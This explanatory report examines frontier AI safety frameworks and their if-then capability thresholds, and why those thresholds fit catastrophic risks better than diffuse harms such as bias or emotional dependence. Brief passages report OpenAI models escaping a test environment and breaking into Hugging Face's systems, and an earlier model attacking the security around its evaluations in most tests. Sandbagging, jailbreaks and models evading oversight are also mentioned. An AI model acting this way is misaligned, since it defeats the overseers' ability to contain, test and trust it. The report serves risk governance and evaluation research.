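# Why if-then capability thresholds fit catastrophic AI risks better than diffuse harms

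## What if-then commitments, catastrophic risks and diffuse harms are

In its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promises to hold back any AI model that could give someone with a basic technical background in a relevant field real help in making a known biological or chemical weapon, until it has safeguards strong enough to prevent that use. OpenAI makes similar promises about cyberattacks and about AI systems that speed up AI research.

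A promise of this form is an if-then commitment. Karnofsky (2024), in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, set out the general pattern: if a model has capability X, safeguards Y must be in place, and the developer delays release or further development until they are. The capability in the "if" half is the capability threshold, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire and Google DeepMind calls a critical capability level. Karnofsky argues that these commitments are appealing partly because people who disagree about how soon dangerous AI will arrive can accept the same one. Those who expect it soon can look forward to real protections, and those who expect it late or never can assume that the developer will do little more than run some tests.

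A frontier safety framework is the published policy that contains a developer's if-then commitments. Most companies have their own name for it. OpenAI's framework has two threshold levels. At the "High" level, the company must have safeguards before it releases a model, and at the "Critical" level, it must have them while it is still developing the model.

In the summer of 2026 a model reached the upper level for the first time. On August 7 OpenAI concluded that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical abilities in cyberattack (OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, 2026). On September 1 it confirmed this and said it had delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen protections (OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, 2026). It released Astra with those protections two days later (OpenAI's *Safety overview*, 2026).

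It is hard to tell how much of that delay the commitment caused. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, reported that the framework had bound OpenAI to pause development at the Critical threshold. But in July, other OpenAI models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI links its two-week pause in some training to that incident. Its largest training run stayed on hold until August 28, while smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls.

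### Catastrophic risk and diffuse harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, which developers usually define by a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage. OpenAI uses the term "severe harm", which its 2025 framework defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The first version, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used the same dollar figure but referred only to "many individuals" instead of thousands of people.

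By the 2025 measure, an attack that locked one hospital out of its computers for a week would be a serious crime but fall far short of a catastrophe. OpenAI says its wider safety work covers many harms below the threshold, and that it set the threshold high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. The industry has no agreed figure. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a report from a body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, refers to tens of billions of dollars, and some legal definitions start even lower.

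Diffuse harm adds up from many small effects spread over many people, with no single large event. Bias, misinformation and emotional harm can all add up this way. A model that sorts job applications for an employer might rank people with foreign-sounding names slightly below equally qualified rivals. Someone might ask a chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together, get a confident wrong answer and repeat it to a relative. A lonely teenager might talk every night to a chatbot that endorses whatever he types, and over some months stop seeing his friends.

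"Diffuse" describes how a harm is spread, not how severe it is for each person. The relative could die from the wrong medicine, and the teenager could die from his isolation. The total harm can also be large. Suppose a product has 100 million users and in one year pushes one in 20,000 of them into a crisis that ends in grave injury. That is 5,000 people, which is within the "thousands" of OpenAI's definition, although nobody could point to the day on which the disaster happened.

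That definition doesn't require the injuries to come from one event, so size alone can't explain why the frameworks exclude diffuse harms. OpenAI also applies other tests, including whether the harm would be immediate or impossible to remedy.

### Capability, propensity and realised harm

Capability is what a model can do, propensity is what it tends to do in ordinary use, and realised harm is harm that has already happened to someone. People discussing AI risk often conflate the three, and much of the argument over diffuse harms depends on distinguishing them.

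OpenAI's tests of Astra include a clear example of the first two. To measure capability, experts had the model attack a browser and an operating system with strong defences. Astra found previously unknown flaws and combined them into working attacks. One of these escaped the browser's protective enclosure and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a web file. Developers can learn from results like this what the model can do under elicitation, which means trying hard to get the most out of it.

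To measure propensity, OpenAI gave models the hardest tasks from a hacking evaluation and checked whether they would attack the security systems around the test instead of doing the assigned work. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, attacked those systems in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra, the more capable model, therefore behaved better in these tests, which OpenAI ran without its usual cyber safeguards and which do not describe normal use. Measuring only capability would have shown that Astra was the more dangerous tool, but not that it was less inclined to misbehave unprompted.

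The July break-in, which did not involve Astra, counts as realised harm. According to Forlini, it reached Hugging Face and four other services that OpenAI has not named.

Frameworks mostly set their triggers on capability. This makes sense for the risks they cover, because a developer can test a capability before release but can record harm only after it has happened. OpenAI similarly argues that past deployments teach a company about existing risks, but that new risks may require significant safeguards against harms that have never occurred.

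Capability is a much less useful test for diffuse harms. Any chatbot is able to give a wrong answer about medicines or flatter a lonely teenager. Every model on the market would have crossed a threshold set on that ability years ago, so the threshold wouldn't help a developer decide which models to hold back. The risk depends more on propensity and realised harm, meaning how often a model does these things, to whom, and what happens to them afterwards. A threshold might still work for a more demanding ability, such as being far more persuasive than any human, but the everyday harms above can occur without it.

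### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold specifies what a model can do, such as guide a novice through making a known pathogen. A risk threshold limits the likelihood and severity of harm. For example, it might require that a model add no more than a one-in-a-million chance per year of an attack that kills a thousand people (these figures are made up). A developer needs a good test of the model to apply either threshold, but to apply the risk threshold it also needs to know how many people want to commit such an attack, how many of them would fail for other reasons, and how often its own safeguards would let an attack through.

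Some risk specialists think developers should nonetheless start from the risk threshold. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) take this approach from industries such as aviation and nuclear power in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They argue that a company should first state the most risk it will accept, as a probability and a severity, and then choose measurable signs that a model is approaching that limit. When they scored twelve frameworks against this standard, every company got less than 25% for defining the risk it would tolerate. Many of the thresholds relied on words like "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition.

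In practice, a capability threshold often stands in for a risk threshold that the company has never stated. Developers have not put firm numbers on the risk of either catastrophes or diffuse harms, but for catastrophes they can describe a capability that they believe leads to the harm.

Companies' terms can differ from the ones used here. Meta's framework defines two of its "risk thresholds" by uplift, meaning how much more a person can do with the model than with other available tools. These are closer to what this report calls capability thresholds.

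### From the first frameworks to law

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, came up with the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September, and OpenAI followed in December. Google DeepMind had one too by September 2024.

Between those dates, the idea came close to being an industry norm. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, agreeing to publish such policies by the next summit, held in France in 2025. Four more companies signed later.

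METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published a framework by December 2025: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a March 2026 commentary by Williams and Freund for the research organisation GovAI, also counts twelve. In June 2025 the Frontier Model Forum referred to "more than a dozen" frameworks but named only the six published by its own members.

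Not all twelve policies contain full if-then commitments. METR finds capability thresholds in nine of them and conditions for halting development in eight. The three without capability thresholds are Naver's, Cohere's and NVIDIA's, and Cohere and NVIDIA are also the only two companies that list unlawful discrimination among their risks. This fits the view that thresholds and diffuse harms do not go together, but it is thin evidence. Both companies organise their policies around risks in particular areas of use, which might explain the missing thresholds just as well.

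Anthropic, the first company to adopt if-then commitments, has also loosened the "then" half. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place. According to Williams and Freund, the company argued that a developer that paused alone would fall behind less careful rivals. It also argued that because reaching a threshold triggered burdensome requirements, it had a reason not to declare that a model had reached one. Anthropic kept its existing protections, including those for chemical and biological weapons, and recast many of the stronger ones as recommendations to the whole industry. The newest version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect in July and still opens with such recommendations.

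California's Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. The framework must describe the thresholds they use to judge whether a model has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk. Stelling and colleagues report that developers face fines of up to $1 million for each violation of their own framework, but add that it remains unclear what would count as a violation.

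The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic" risks. A company can show that it meets these duties by signing a Code of Practice, and signatories must give the EU's AI Office a framework. According to Williams and Freund, New York's RAISE Act also builds on such frameworks.

Companies have written a second set of documents to meet their legal duties. On May 28, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which serves as its framework under the California law and as the public summary of the one it must have under the European code. OpenAI kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its own approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document.

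The European code's rules on thresholds are directly relevant to diffuse harms. According to the text that METR reproduces, signatories must define tiers of risk by a model's capabilities, and may also use its propensities, estimates of risk or other suitable measures. A company can therefore write a trigger that depends partly on how a model behaves.

### The dispute

Developers say that thresholds suit extreme risks. The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as an extra layer for a few extreme dangers, chosen for features such as their scale and speed, and says companies manage the broader range of harms by other means. Critics answer that this division reflects what companies have chosen to evaluate. They argue that firms paid for elaborate tests of weapons knowledge and hacking, found that they could set thresholds there, and then attributed the lack of comparable tests for other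 harms to the nature of those harms.

In April 2025, OpenAI said it would stop assessing models before release for their power to persuade or manipulate people (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI now holds that monitoring after release deals with many of these risks better than testing beforehand. If so, a threshold would be the wrong tool for them even with excellent tests. On the critics' view, a company could write a workable if-then commitment for emotional harm once it had put as much effort into measuring that harm as it now puts into measuring cyberattacks.

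## How an if-then commitment works, step by step

Whether a company could write such a commitment for emotional harm depends on what it has to contain. Karnofsky worked through a detailed example about a model that could advise a novice on making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon. The example isn't any company's policy, and Karnofsky left out the commercial and legal concerns that shape real policies. He is not a neutral observer, because he helped develop the idea of if-then commitments, is married to Anthropic's president, and has a financial stake in both Anthropic and OpenAI through that marriage.

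### From a threat model to a threshold

A commitment starts with a threat model, which describes how a model's ability could lead to a particular harm. The threat model here starts from the fact that few people know how to make such a weapon, and very few of those want to. Karnofsky hypothesizes that an expert could coach a novice remotely if the two stayed in close touch and exchanged pictures and video during the work. A model as good as that expert would give the same help to anyone who can use the app, including the few people who want to cause mass deaths.

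Any step in this path could turn out to be weak. Karnofsky notes that experts disagree about how easily even a trained person could make a biological weapon on a modest budget. Governments could also block another step, for instance by restricting the supplies an attacker would need. Writing the path down lets other people find these weak points before a company spends money on tests and safeguards.

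The capability threshold turns the path into something a tester can check. Karnofsky imagines a malicious person with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months to spend, and no deep expertise in the field. The model crosses the threshold if its advice would give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10%. These figures are illustrative, but a threshold needs some figures. If it were just "significantly helps a novice", one careful tester might picture a biology student and another a plumber, and they could disagree about whether the same model had crossed it.

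A developer also has to choose what to compare the model with. OpenAI measures uplift in biology and chemistry against the tools available in 2021, and Google measures it against a world without generative AI. Both baselines are fixed. This matters because if a developer compared each model only with the previous one, its models could gradually become dangerous without any single comparison showing a large increase.

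### Where the number comes from

Karnofsky does not derive the 10%, but such a number could be derived from a risk threshold. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, recommend that companies set risk thresholds, use them to help choose capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. They recommend this last step because risk is harder to estimate reliably than capability, even though risk thresholds are better justified.

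Some invented figures show how the derivation could go. Suppose a developer will accept at most one additional attack per century, or 0.01 a year. It estimates that someone makes a serious attempt once every two years (0.5 a year) and that the police stop four out of five of these people, which leaves one in five (0.2). If novices almost never succeed without the model, the most that the model may add to each remaining attempt's chance of success is:

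0.01 ÷ (0.5 × 0.2) = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

The threshold is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. If the police stopped three in five attempts instead of four in five, it would fall to 5 points. If they still stopped four in five but five people a year made an attempt, it would fall to 1 point. Still, the developer can make these guesses once and let outsiders dispute them. Without the derivation, it would make the same guesses without stating them every time it released a model.

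### The range of tests

Nobody can run the experiment that would settle whether a model has crossed the threshold. Researchers would have to recruit capable people with no relevant expertise, give them all basic equipment, textbooks and a search engine, give half of them the model too, and tell everyone to make and release the weapon. Then they would count the successes in each group. Karnofsky describes this experiment because every practical test is an attempt to predict its result.

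The nearest safe version keeps the two groups but has participants work in a laboratory on harmless tasks about as difficult as the hardest parts of the real work. This is slow and expensive. Even recruiting takes time, and a developer may have a new model ready before the study ends.

Researchers can also run the study with a human expert in place of the model. Half the participants can message the expert whenever they like and the other half can't. The results show where novices get stuck and which advice helps them continue, though they don't measure any particular model's abilities. Testers can then turn the message logs into questions for a model. The study also tests the threat model itself. If novices fail even with a real expert on call, an AI version of that expert is less of a threat than Karnofsky's hypothesis suggests.

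Sets of questions about chemistry and biology are among the easiest tests to run. Developers can use them on every new version of a model, and they were the most common kind of test when Karnofsky wrote in 2024.

Studies of human participants come closer to the real question but are hard to compare. Gupta et al. (2026) note that existing studies of weapons uplift differ in whom they count as a non-expert, which threats they cover, what they compare the model with, how they score the results and what result would count as crossing a threshold. They propose a standard procedure that fixes each of these choices separately. The threshold is easy to overlook, but if it isn't set in advance, a company can see how much the model helped people and then decide whether that was too much.

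### What an easy test can and cannot show

Question sets and laboratory stand-ins are proxy tests, which are easier or safer substitutes for the dangerous task. Failing a proxy test is strong evidence that a model can't do the real task, but passing is much weaker evidence that it can. A model that gets textbook biology wrong is very unlikely to be able to coach a novice through months of laboratory work, but one that gets it all right may still be unable to help when the novice sends a photograph and asks what has gone wrong.

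Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer thinks there is a 20% chance its new model has the dangerous ability. A model with the ability would pass the question set 95% of the time, and a model without it would pass 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it has the ability drops from 20% to about 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to about 28%.

An easy test is therefore useful only as long as models keep failing it. Once a model passes, the test no longer reassures the developer, but it doesn't show that the model is dangerous either.

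Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, suggests preparing for that moment with "limit evals", the hardest tests of a capability that a developer could in principle run within a year or so. For the novice adviser, the model would guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. For cyberattack, professionals as skilled as those in a middling state programme would use the model to attack organisations that had agreed to it, and would then report the flaws they found. Karnofsky mentions a precedent in which Lawrence Livermore Laboratory, an American weapons laboratory, asked physicists fresh from their doctorates to design a nuclear weapon without classified information, to judge how easily such weapons might spread.

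Limit evals also help teams design quicker tests. If a team can argue that a model must be able to pass a quick test in order to pass the limit eval, then a model that fails the quick test is unlikely to have the dangerous ability. Without a limit eval, it is hard to say how a score on a biology quiz relates to the threshold.

Passing a limit eval doesn't prove that a model has the ability, because helping people in a controlled setting is not the same as raising real-world risk. But it leaves the developer with no practical way to show that the model lacks the ability. Karnofsky argues that the developer should then assume a strong possibility that the model has crossed the threshold, and act on it. Anthropic has reasoned similarly about biological weapons. As its models' scores improved, it could no longer confidently rule out that its most advanced model would help people with a basic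 scientific education develop such weapons, and it treated this as enough for a precautionary decision.

### Elicitation

The reasoning from a failed test assumes that the model performed as well as it could. A tester who words the questions badly, or who tests a version trained to refuse them, may see the model fail where a patient attacker could get it to succeed. If poor elicitation cut a dangerous model's pass rate in the invented example from 95% to 60%, the same as a harmless model's, the developer would learn nothing from a failure, and the chance of danger would stay at 20%.

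OpenAI tries to close this gap by testing a version of the model that almost never refuses, on its most powerful settings and with the best supporting software available. It still treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do, because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release. Google faces the same difficulty with weapons and hacking, where outsiders might try harder than its own testers. It sees less of a problem with AI research because it does not expect anyone to put much more effort into using AI for this than Google does itself, so it can also look at how much its own work has sped up.

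A test can also overstate a model's ability, because the model may have memorised similar questions during training. Test designers therefore try to keep their questions and solutions off the public web. A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's answer is either to find a testing method that overcomes sandbagging or to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

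### The alert threshold

Developers test at intervals, so a model can cross a capability threshold between tests. To guard against this, they set an alert threshold, a lower test result that indicates the capability threshold may be close.

Imagine a scale on which the capability threshold is 100. Models improve by 4 points a month, the developer tests every six months, and it allows 10 points for ability that weak elicitation may have missed. Then:

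alert threshold = 100 − (4 × 6) − 10 = 66.

A model that scores 65 might really have an ability of 75. If progress continues at 4 points a month, its successor would be at 99 six months later, just short of the capability threshold of 100. The successor to a model that scores 66 could reach 100 by the next test, so the alert threshold is 66. If progress doubled to 8 points a month, the alert threshold would have to fall to 42, but the developer could raise it back to 66 by testing every three months instead of every six.

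This margin leaves almost no time to build safeguards. The model that scored 65 did not trigger the alert, and by the next test it is one point from the threshold. A developer that needs three months to prepare them should subtract another 12 points and set the alert at 54.

Anthropic built a similar margin into its first policy in 2023, which Karnofsky quotes. The company measured progress in "effective compute", planned to test after every fourfold increase, and aimed for a buffer equal to a sixfold increase. The arithmetic is easy in both cases, but the inputs are hard to choose because abilities can jump between one model and the next, and no single scale covers both answering exam questions and coaching a novice. The 10 points for elicitation are an estimate of ability that the testers did not see.

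### Safeguards, remaining risk and delay

Once a model crosses the threshold, the "then" half of the commitment applies. In Karnofsky's example, the developer may offer the model only in ways that reliably prevent a determined person from getting the advice. It may store the model only where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. A developer that can't meet these conditions should neither release the model nor keep it.

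Both protections are necessary because anyone who has the weights can train the refusals out of the model. Refusals are also unreliable on their own because users keep finding "jailbreaks", patterns of dialogue that get a model to break its rules. Developers therefore add monitoring, in which automated systems and human reviewers look for dangerous requests and cut off the people who make them. Some developers also restrict who gets access. A "red team" tests the safeguards as a whole by trying to get the dangerous advice out of the model. Karnofsky says the team should approve the safeguards only if it can't get that advice.

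The security a model needs depends on who might want to steal it. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) recommends protecting models that cross the weapons threshold against insiders and well-resourced groups outside government. Google reasons that the people who would gain most from a model's help with such weapons are unlikely to be skilled enough to steal it from a company with better defences. For a model that could fully automate the work of its own AI researchers, Google recommends much stronger security, and adds that the whole field would have to adopt it.

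Safeguards don't stop everyone, so the developer has to judge the remaining risk. With the invented figures from before, a model that gave each remaining attacker a 60% chance of success would add 0.06 attacks a year (0.5 × 0.2 × 0.6), six times the limit. To meet the limit, the safeguards would have to stop at least five out of six of these attackers from getting the model's help.

Companies don't publish calculations like this. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and Google asks whether they have brought the risk to an "acceptable level". When a model has reached a critical capability level, Google requires a safety case, which is an argument that the safeguards are sufficient and that can be assessed. Google concedes that its judgements will often be partly subjective.

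Both companies consider marginal risk, which is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and rival models already make possible. Google regards a release as less likely to add risk if another company already offers an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards in that situation only if doing so does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, it announces the change, and it remains more protective than the rival. This makes sense because withholding a model does not protect people from a danger that available models already pose. But it also means that one careless company can lower the standard for several others.

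If the remaining risk is too high, the developer waits. Karnofsky expects this will usually mean pausing development when warning signs appear, before the model reaches the threshold. He also hopes the prospect of a delay will lead companies to prepare early. A company that expects the dangerous ability in two years, and knows it will have to hold the model back without good security, has a reason to hire security engineers now. But he accepts that early voluntary commitments might need an escape clause in case a developer outside the commitment is close to building a more capable model.

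### How OpenAI and Google apply the design

Karnofsky's novice adviser corresponds roughly to OpenAI's High level for biology and chemistry. OpenAI uses "High" for abilities that significantly increase existing ways of causing severe harm, and "Critical" for abilities that open up new ones with no ready precedent. It sets a score in advance for each of its automated tests. A model that reaches the score may have crossed a threshold, but the score doesn't trigger the commitment automatically. An internal advisory group first reviews all the evidence, may ask experts for deeper studies, and makes a recommendation to the company's leaders.

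This leaves much to the company's discretion. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the 2025 version, notes that the framework gives no details of the capability tests and does not yet specify the responses to Critical abilities. OpenAI instead promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

OpenAI applied that promise to Astra, which scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI worried that the model had seen some of the material in training, so it built a new version from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) says the company acted in August because it could not rule out Critical ability. This follows the reasoning behind proxy tests, which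 is that once a model passes them, the developer should act without waiting for certainty.

The pause that followed exempted any work on Astra that already met the new security controls, so it was narrower than "halt further development" seems to require. OpenAI could reply that the promised halt would end once it had specified stricter controls, which it had done by mid-August. The wording supports either reading. A firmer commitment would have specified which activities had to stop and what would allow them to restart.

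The safeguards were layered, as in Karnofsky's example. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cyberattack jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because some requests still got through, OpenAI also relied on monitoring, and at first it offered the most advanced cyber abilities only to a small group of testers. In August, the company estimated that monitoring its models during development added roughly 20% to the computing power the work required.

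OpenAI said in August that it would revise the Preparedness Framework. It still used the Critical definition from April 2025 when it classified Astra in September.

Google builds in an explicit safety margin by setting alert thresholds slightly below its critical capability levels, in case a model reaches one of those levels before the next full assessment. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. The plan usually consists mainly of safeguards. But if Google judges that the risk is still acceptable and the model is still far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold instead, which is reasonable when a test has turned out to be easier than its designers intended. Reaching an alert threshold therefore commits Google to investigate, but not necessarily to add safeguards.

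The current version, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and was still the newest in late September, according to *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026). It adds "tracked capability levels", which are lower thresholds for significant but not severe harm. Google has set one for weapons and another for models able to get around basic human oversight. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, includes assessments against both kinds of level. A company can evidently apply the same process to smaller harms when it has a capability to test for.

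### Five conditions

Each step of an if-then commitment depends on the risk having a particular feature. Karnofsky's criteria for a good threshold include a plausible threat model, very high potential damage and safeguards that are hard to put in place. For the whole sequence to work, the risk must meet five conditions.

1. There is a known causal path from the model to the harm. A developer that can't describe the path doesn't know which ability to test for or where a safeguard would interrupt it.

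2. The harm depends on a capability that a model may or may not have. If attackers would do just as well with a search engine, or if every model on the market already has the ability, crossing the threshold makes no difference to the risk.

3. A test is available before release. It can be a rough one, provided that failing it is real evidence that the model lacks the ability.

4. A safeguard exists that would substantially reduce the risk. Karnofsky adds that it should be difficult or slow to put in place, because a developer can simply adopt a cheap and easy safeguard straight away, without waiting for a threshold.

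5. There is a reason to act before any harm appears. Karnofsky contrasts weapons with fraud, where the first AI-assisted schemes might push banks to improve their detection before the losses grew very large. A single attack with a biological weapon could kill a great many people before anyone had the chance to learn from it.

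## The reasons developers give for covering only some risks

Developers have published their own tests for deciding which risks belong in a frontier safety framework. These tests overlap with the five conditions above, which describe when an if-then commitment can work, but they also help a developer decide which risks deserve its most expensive precautions. A developer may leave out a harm it considers too small, even if a commitment could handle it.

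### OpenAI's five criteria

OpenAI sets thresholds for a capability if the risk it creates is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. It calls these capabilities Tracked Categories and currently has three: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement.

OpenAI considers a risk *plausible* if it can identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm, and *severe* if a plausible threat model leads to harm that meets the company's thresholds for casualties or economic damage. As worded, the two criteria are nearly the same, since both require a plausible path to very large harm.

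*Measurable* means OpenAI can build or adopt tests of capabilities that "closely track" the potential for that harm. A precise test can still fall short of this requirement. For example, an easy biology quiz no longer tracks the potential for harm once models pass it.

A risk is *net new* if nobody could bring about the same outcome with tools like those available in 2021 and no frontier AI. OpenAI counts the scale, the cost and the person responsible as part of the outcome, so a novice making a biological weapon with a model's help would count as net new, even though some experts could already make one in 2021.

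The last criterion, *instantaneous or irremediable*, covers harms that people feel at once and harms that become inevitable because no feasible remedy exists. Since either condition is enough, a slow harm can qualify if nobody could undo it. For example, a model can reach OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement by making AI progress five times as fast for several months. That is not instantaneous, but OpenAI says it tracks self-improvement partly because the risk may be irremediable.

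Some capabilities do not meet the criteria but could still contribute to severe harm. OpenAI puts these in Research Categories, for which it promises to develop threat models and better tests. One category covers nuclear and radiological weapons. In its 2026 legal framework, OpenAI explains that it cannot fully study the development of nuclear weapons outside a classified setting because much of the relevant knowledge is secret.

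A risk that OpenAI can't yet measure well can still have a place in the framework. Bias, false information and emotional harm appear in neither set of categories, which suggests that OpenAI thinks they fall short on severity, novelty or speed, not just measurability.

### The Frontier Model Forum's four features

The Frontier Model Forum describes frameworks as "especially valuable" for risks that share four features, which leaves room for using them elsewhere.

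*Heightened marginal risk* means that the model makes harm easier than search engines and other existing tools already do. For example, it might let unskilled people build chemical weapons that previously only well-funded states could make. This resembles OpenAI's "net new" criterion. However, some developers compare their models with whatever is available at the time, which the Forum warns can lead to gradual "risk creep".

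*Severity and scale* refers to serious harm to many people or very large economic damage. The Forum notes that governments also sort risks by size. Britain's National Risk Register, for instance, classes an event as catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or causes tens of billions of pounds of damage. Sorting risks this way lets an organisation match its resources to the danger.

*Credibility* requires a believable path to extreme harm, but not a likely one. The Forum argues that some catastrophes would be so bad that developers should include improbable scenarios, and it admits that developers have limited evidence about how such harms might happen. Karnofsky likewise wrote in December 2024 that none of the threat models behind his proposed thresholds had yet led to an in-depth public report. By contrast, a developer can observe a chatbot giving wrong answers about medicines today,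 so better evidence can't be the reason for covering catastrophes and leaving out diffuse harms.

*Velocity and irreversibility* means the effects could be instantaneous, or impossible to reverse once triggered. The Forum adds that such risks usually give too little warning before they fully materialise, so developers may not have time to respond.

The Forum doesn't include measurability among the four features, but it argues that countries generally recognise the risks that frameworks cover, and that international laws and norms already apply to some of them. It says this is not necessarily true of other AI risks, where "cultural factors might shape how they are perceived". The Forum thinks this wide agreement makes extreme risks especially well suited to safety engineering methods, such as defined limits and tests of whether safeguards work.

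The remark about culture applies to some diffuse harms more than others. Countries disagree about what counts as unfair discrimination or acceptable political speech, so a company would struggle to set one limit for the whole world. This problem doesn't arise when a chatbot recommends a fatal combination of medicines, because countries agree that this is bad.

### Karnofsky's criteria and the limit he sets

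Karnofsky has five criteria for a good threshold. The threat model should be plausible, the potential damage very high, and the safeguards challenging to put in place. The description of the capability should be specific enough to guide the design of a limit eval, and the capability should be one that might emerge relatively soon.

For damage, he looks for a nontrivial chance of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial chance of one costing more than $10 billion. He says safeguards should, in principle, prevent more expected damage than they cost, and the cost includes the benefits people lose when a developer delays or restricts a model.

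Some diffuse harms could pass that test. A 5% chance of a $100 billion catastrophe has an expected cost of $5 billion, the same as a harm that is certain to cost 50 million people $100 each. Expected damage alone gives no reason to prevent the catastrophe first. The diffuse harm is more likely to fail because models already have the capability behind it, rather than being about to gain it.

In his earlier paper, Karnofsky writes that if-then commitments are mainly for areas where preventing harm, as opposed to responding to it, is feasible and important. He writes that risks that build up over many smaller incidents "may be too hard to anticipate or prepare for in advance", and suggests that the best approach may be to notice them and react.

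Karnofsky makes this remark cautiously, in a list of limitations, and doesn't work through an example. He says people may not foresee how small incidents will add up, but he doesn't claim that the incidents matter less or that nobody can count them. This is a good reason not to write thresholds for social effects that nobody has yet imagined. It is a weaker reason not to write them for harms like a lonely teenager's dependence on a chatbot, because developers already know this can happen.

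Karnofsky has financial ties to Anthropic and OpenAI, but he argues in the same paper that AI developers should face stricter regulation than they would choose for themselves.

### How companies word their scope

Meta comes closest to saying outright that it can exclude a harm for being slow. Its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, announced in April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI*, covers risks that are plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. Meta has no separate criterion for measurability, but a plausible risk must include at least one scenario that the company can simulate. OpenAI says an earlier Meta framework helped inspire its own criteria.

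Meta acknowledges that some catastrophic harms may fall outside the framework because they don't meet all four criteria. For example, they may "unfold gradually", or people may be able to partly remedy them. Meta calls these harms serious and says its other safety and integrity processes deal with them.

Meta's list of covered outcomes fits awkwardly with this rule. It includes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss from fraud, extortion and scams, including "pig butchering", in which a criminal spends weeks or months winning a victim's trust before taking the money. The total loss would consist of many separate losses, and Karnofsky used fraud as an example of a harm that banks might learn to control after the first cases. But unlike ordinary chatbot errors, fraud involves a criminal who needs a new capability. Meta gives the example of an AI that runs tens of thousands of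 realistic social media and financial accounts with little human help. A developer can test for that capability before release.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) leaves "more culturally contextual risks" to the company's broader AI governance programme, because they depend heavily on how people use a model and on laws and norms that vary between regions. It gives bias and discrimination as examples of context-sensitive risks. Microsoft expects companies that build products on its models to do further testing and add their own protections. This is reasonable for a hiring tool, since Microsoft can't know in advance which jobs or applicants a customer will use it for. It is less convincing when the developer also runs a chatbot itself, because then no other company is better placed to act.

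The other companies explain their scope more briefly. Anthropic wants to keep its Responsible Scaling Policy focused on the catastrophic risks it prioritises most. It says that other risks are also important, and that its Usage Policy and research on societal impacts address them. It gives no number of deaths or dollars for catastrophic risks, but cites existential threats and the "fundamental destabilization of global systems" as examples. Google restricts its framework mainly to severe risks from "high-impact capabilities" and leaves other risks to its wider responsibility and safety practices.

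Amazon covers severe risks that are unique to frontier models as they grow and that need specialised tests and safeguards. It leaves other risks to a responsible AI programme with eight "dimensions". Most bias and factual error would not count as unique to frontier models, since small and old models produce them too.

These scope statements mostly refer to other policies in general terms, without specifying which ones cover bias, misinformation or users' wellbeing. Other company documents are sometimes more specific. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says the company addresses persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. Microsoft's *2026 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026) describes policies for sensitive interactions between people and AI, and training for older adults affected by AI-enabled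 scams.

When a company moves a harm to another policy, it may still take the harm seriously, but the framework's promise of delay no longer applies to that harm. Google says considerations outside its framework may lead to stricter protections than the framework specifies, and Meta says considerations outside its own framework may affect its final decision on whether to release a model. Neither framework specifies what finding about bias or wellbeing would have either effect.

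NVIDIA and Cohere organise their frameworks around areas of use and cover a different set of risks. According to METR's summary, Cohere's list includes malware, child sexual exploitation, insecure code and outputs that lead to illegal discrimination. NVIDIA lists unlawful discrimination "at-scale" alongside cyberattack and weapons. Because both companies refer to illegal discrimination, they can rely on existing legal standards, which partly answers the Forum's point about culture.

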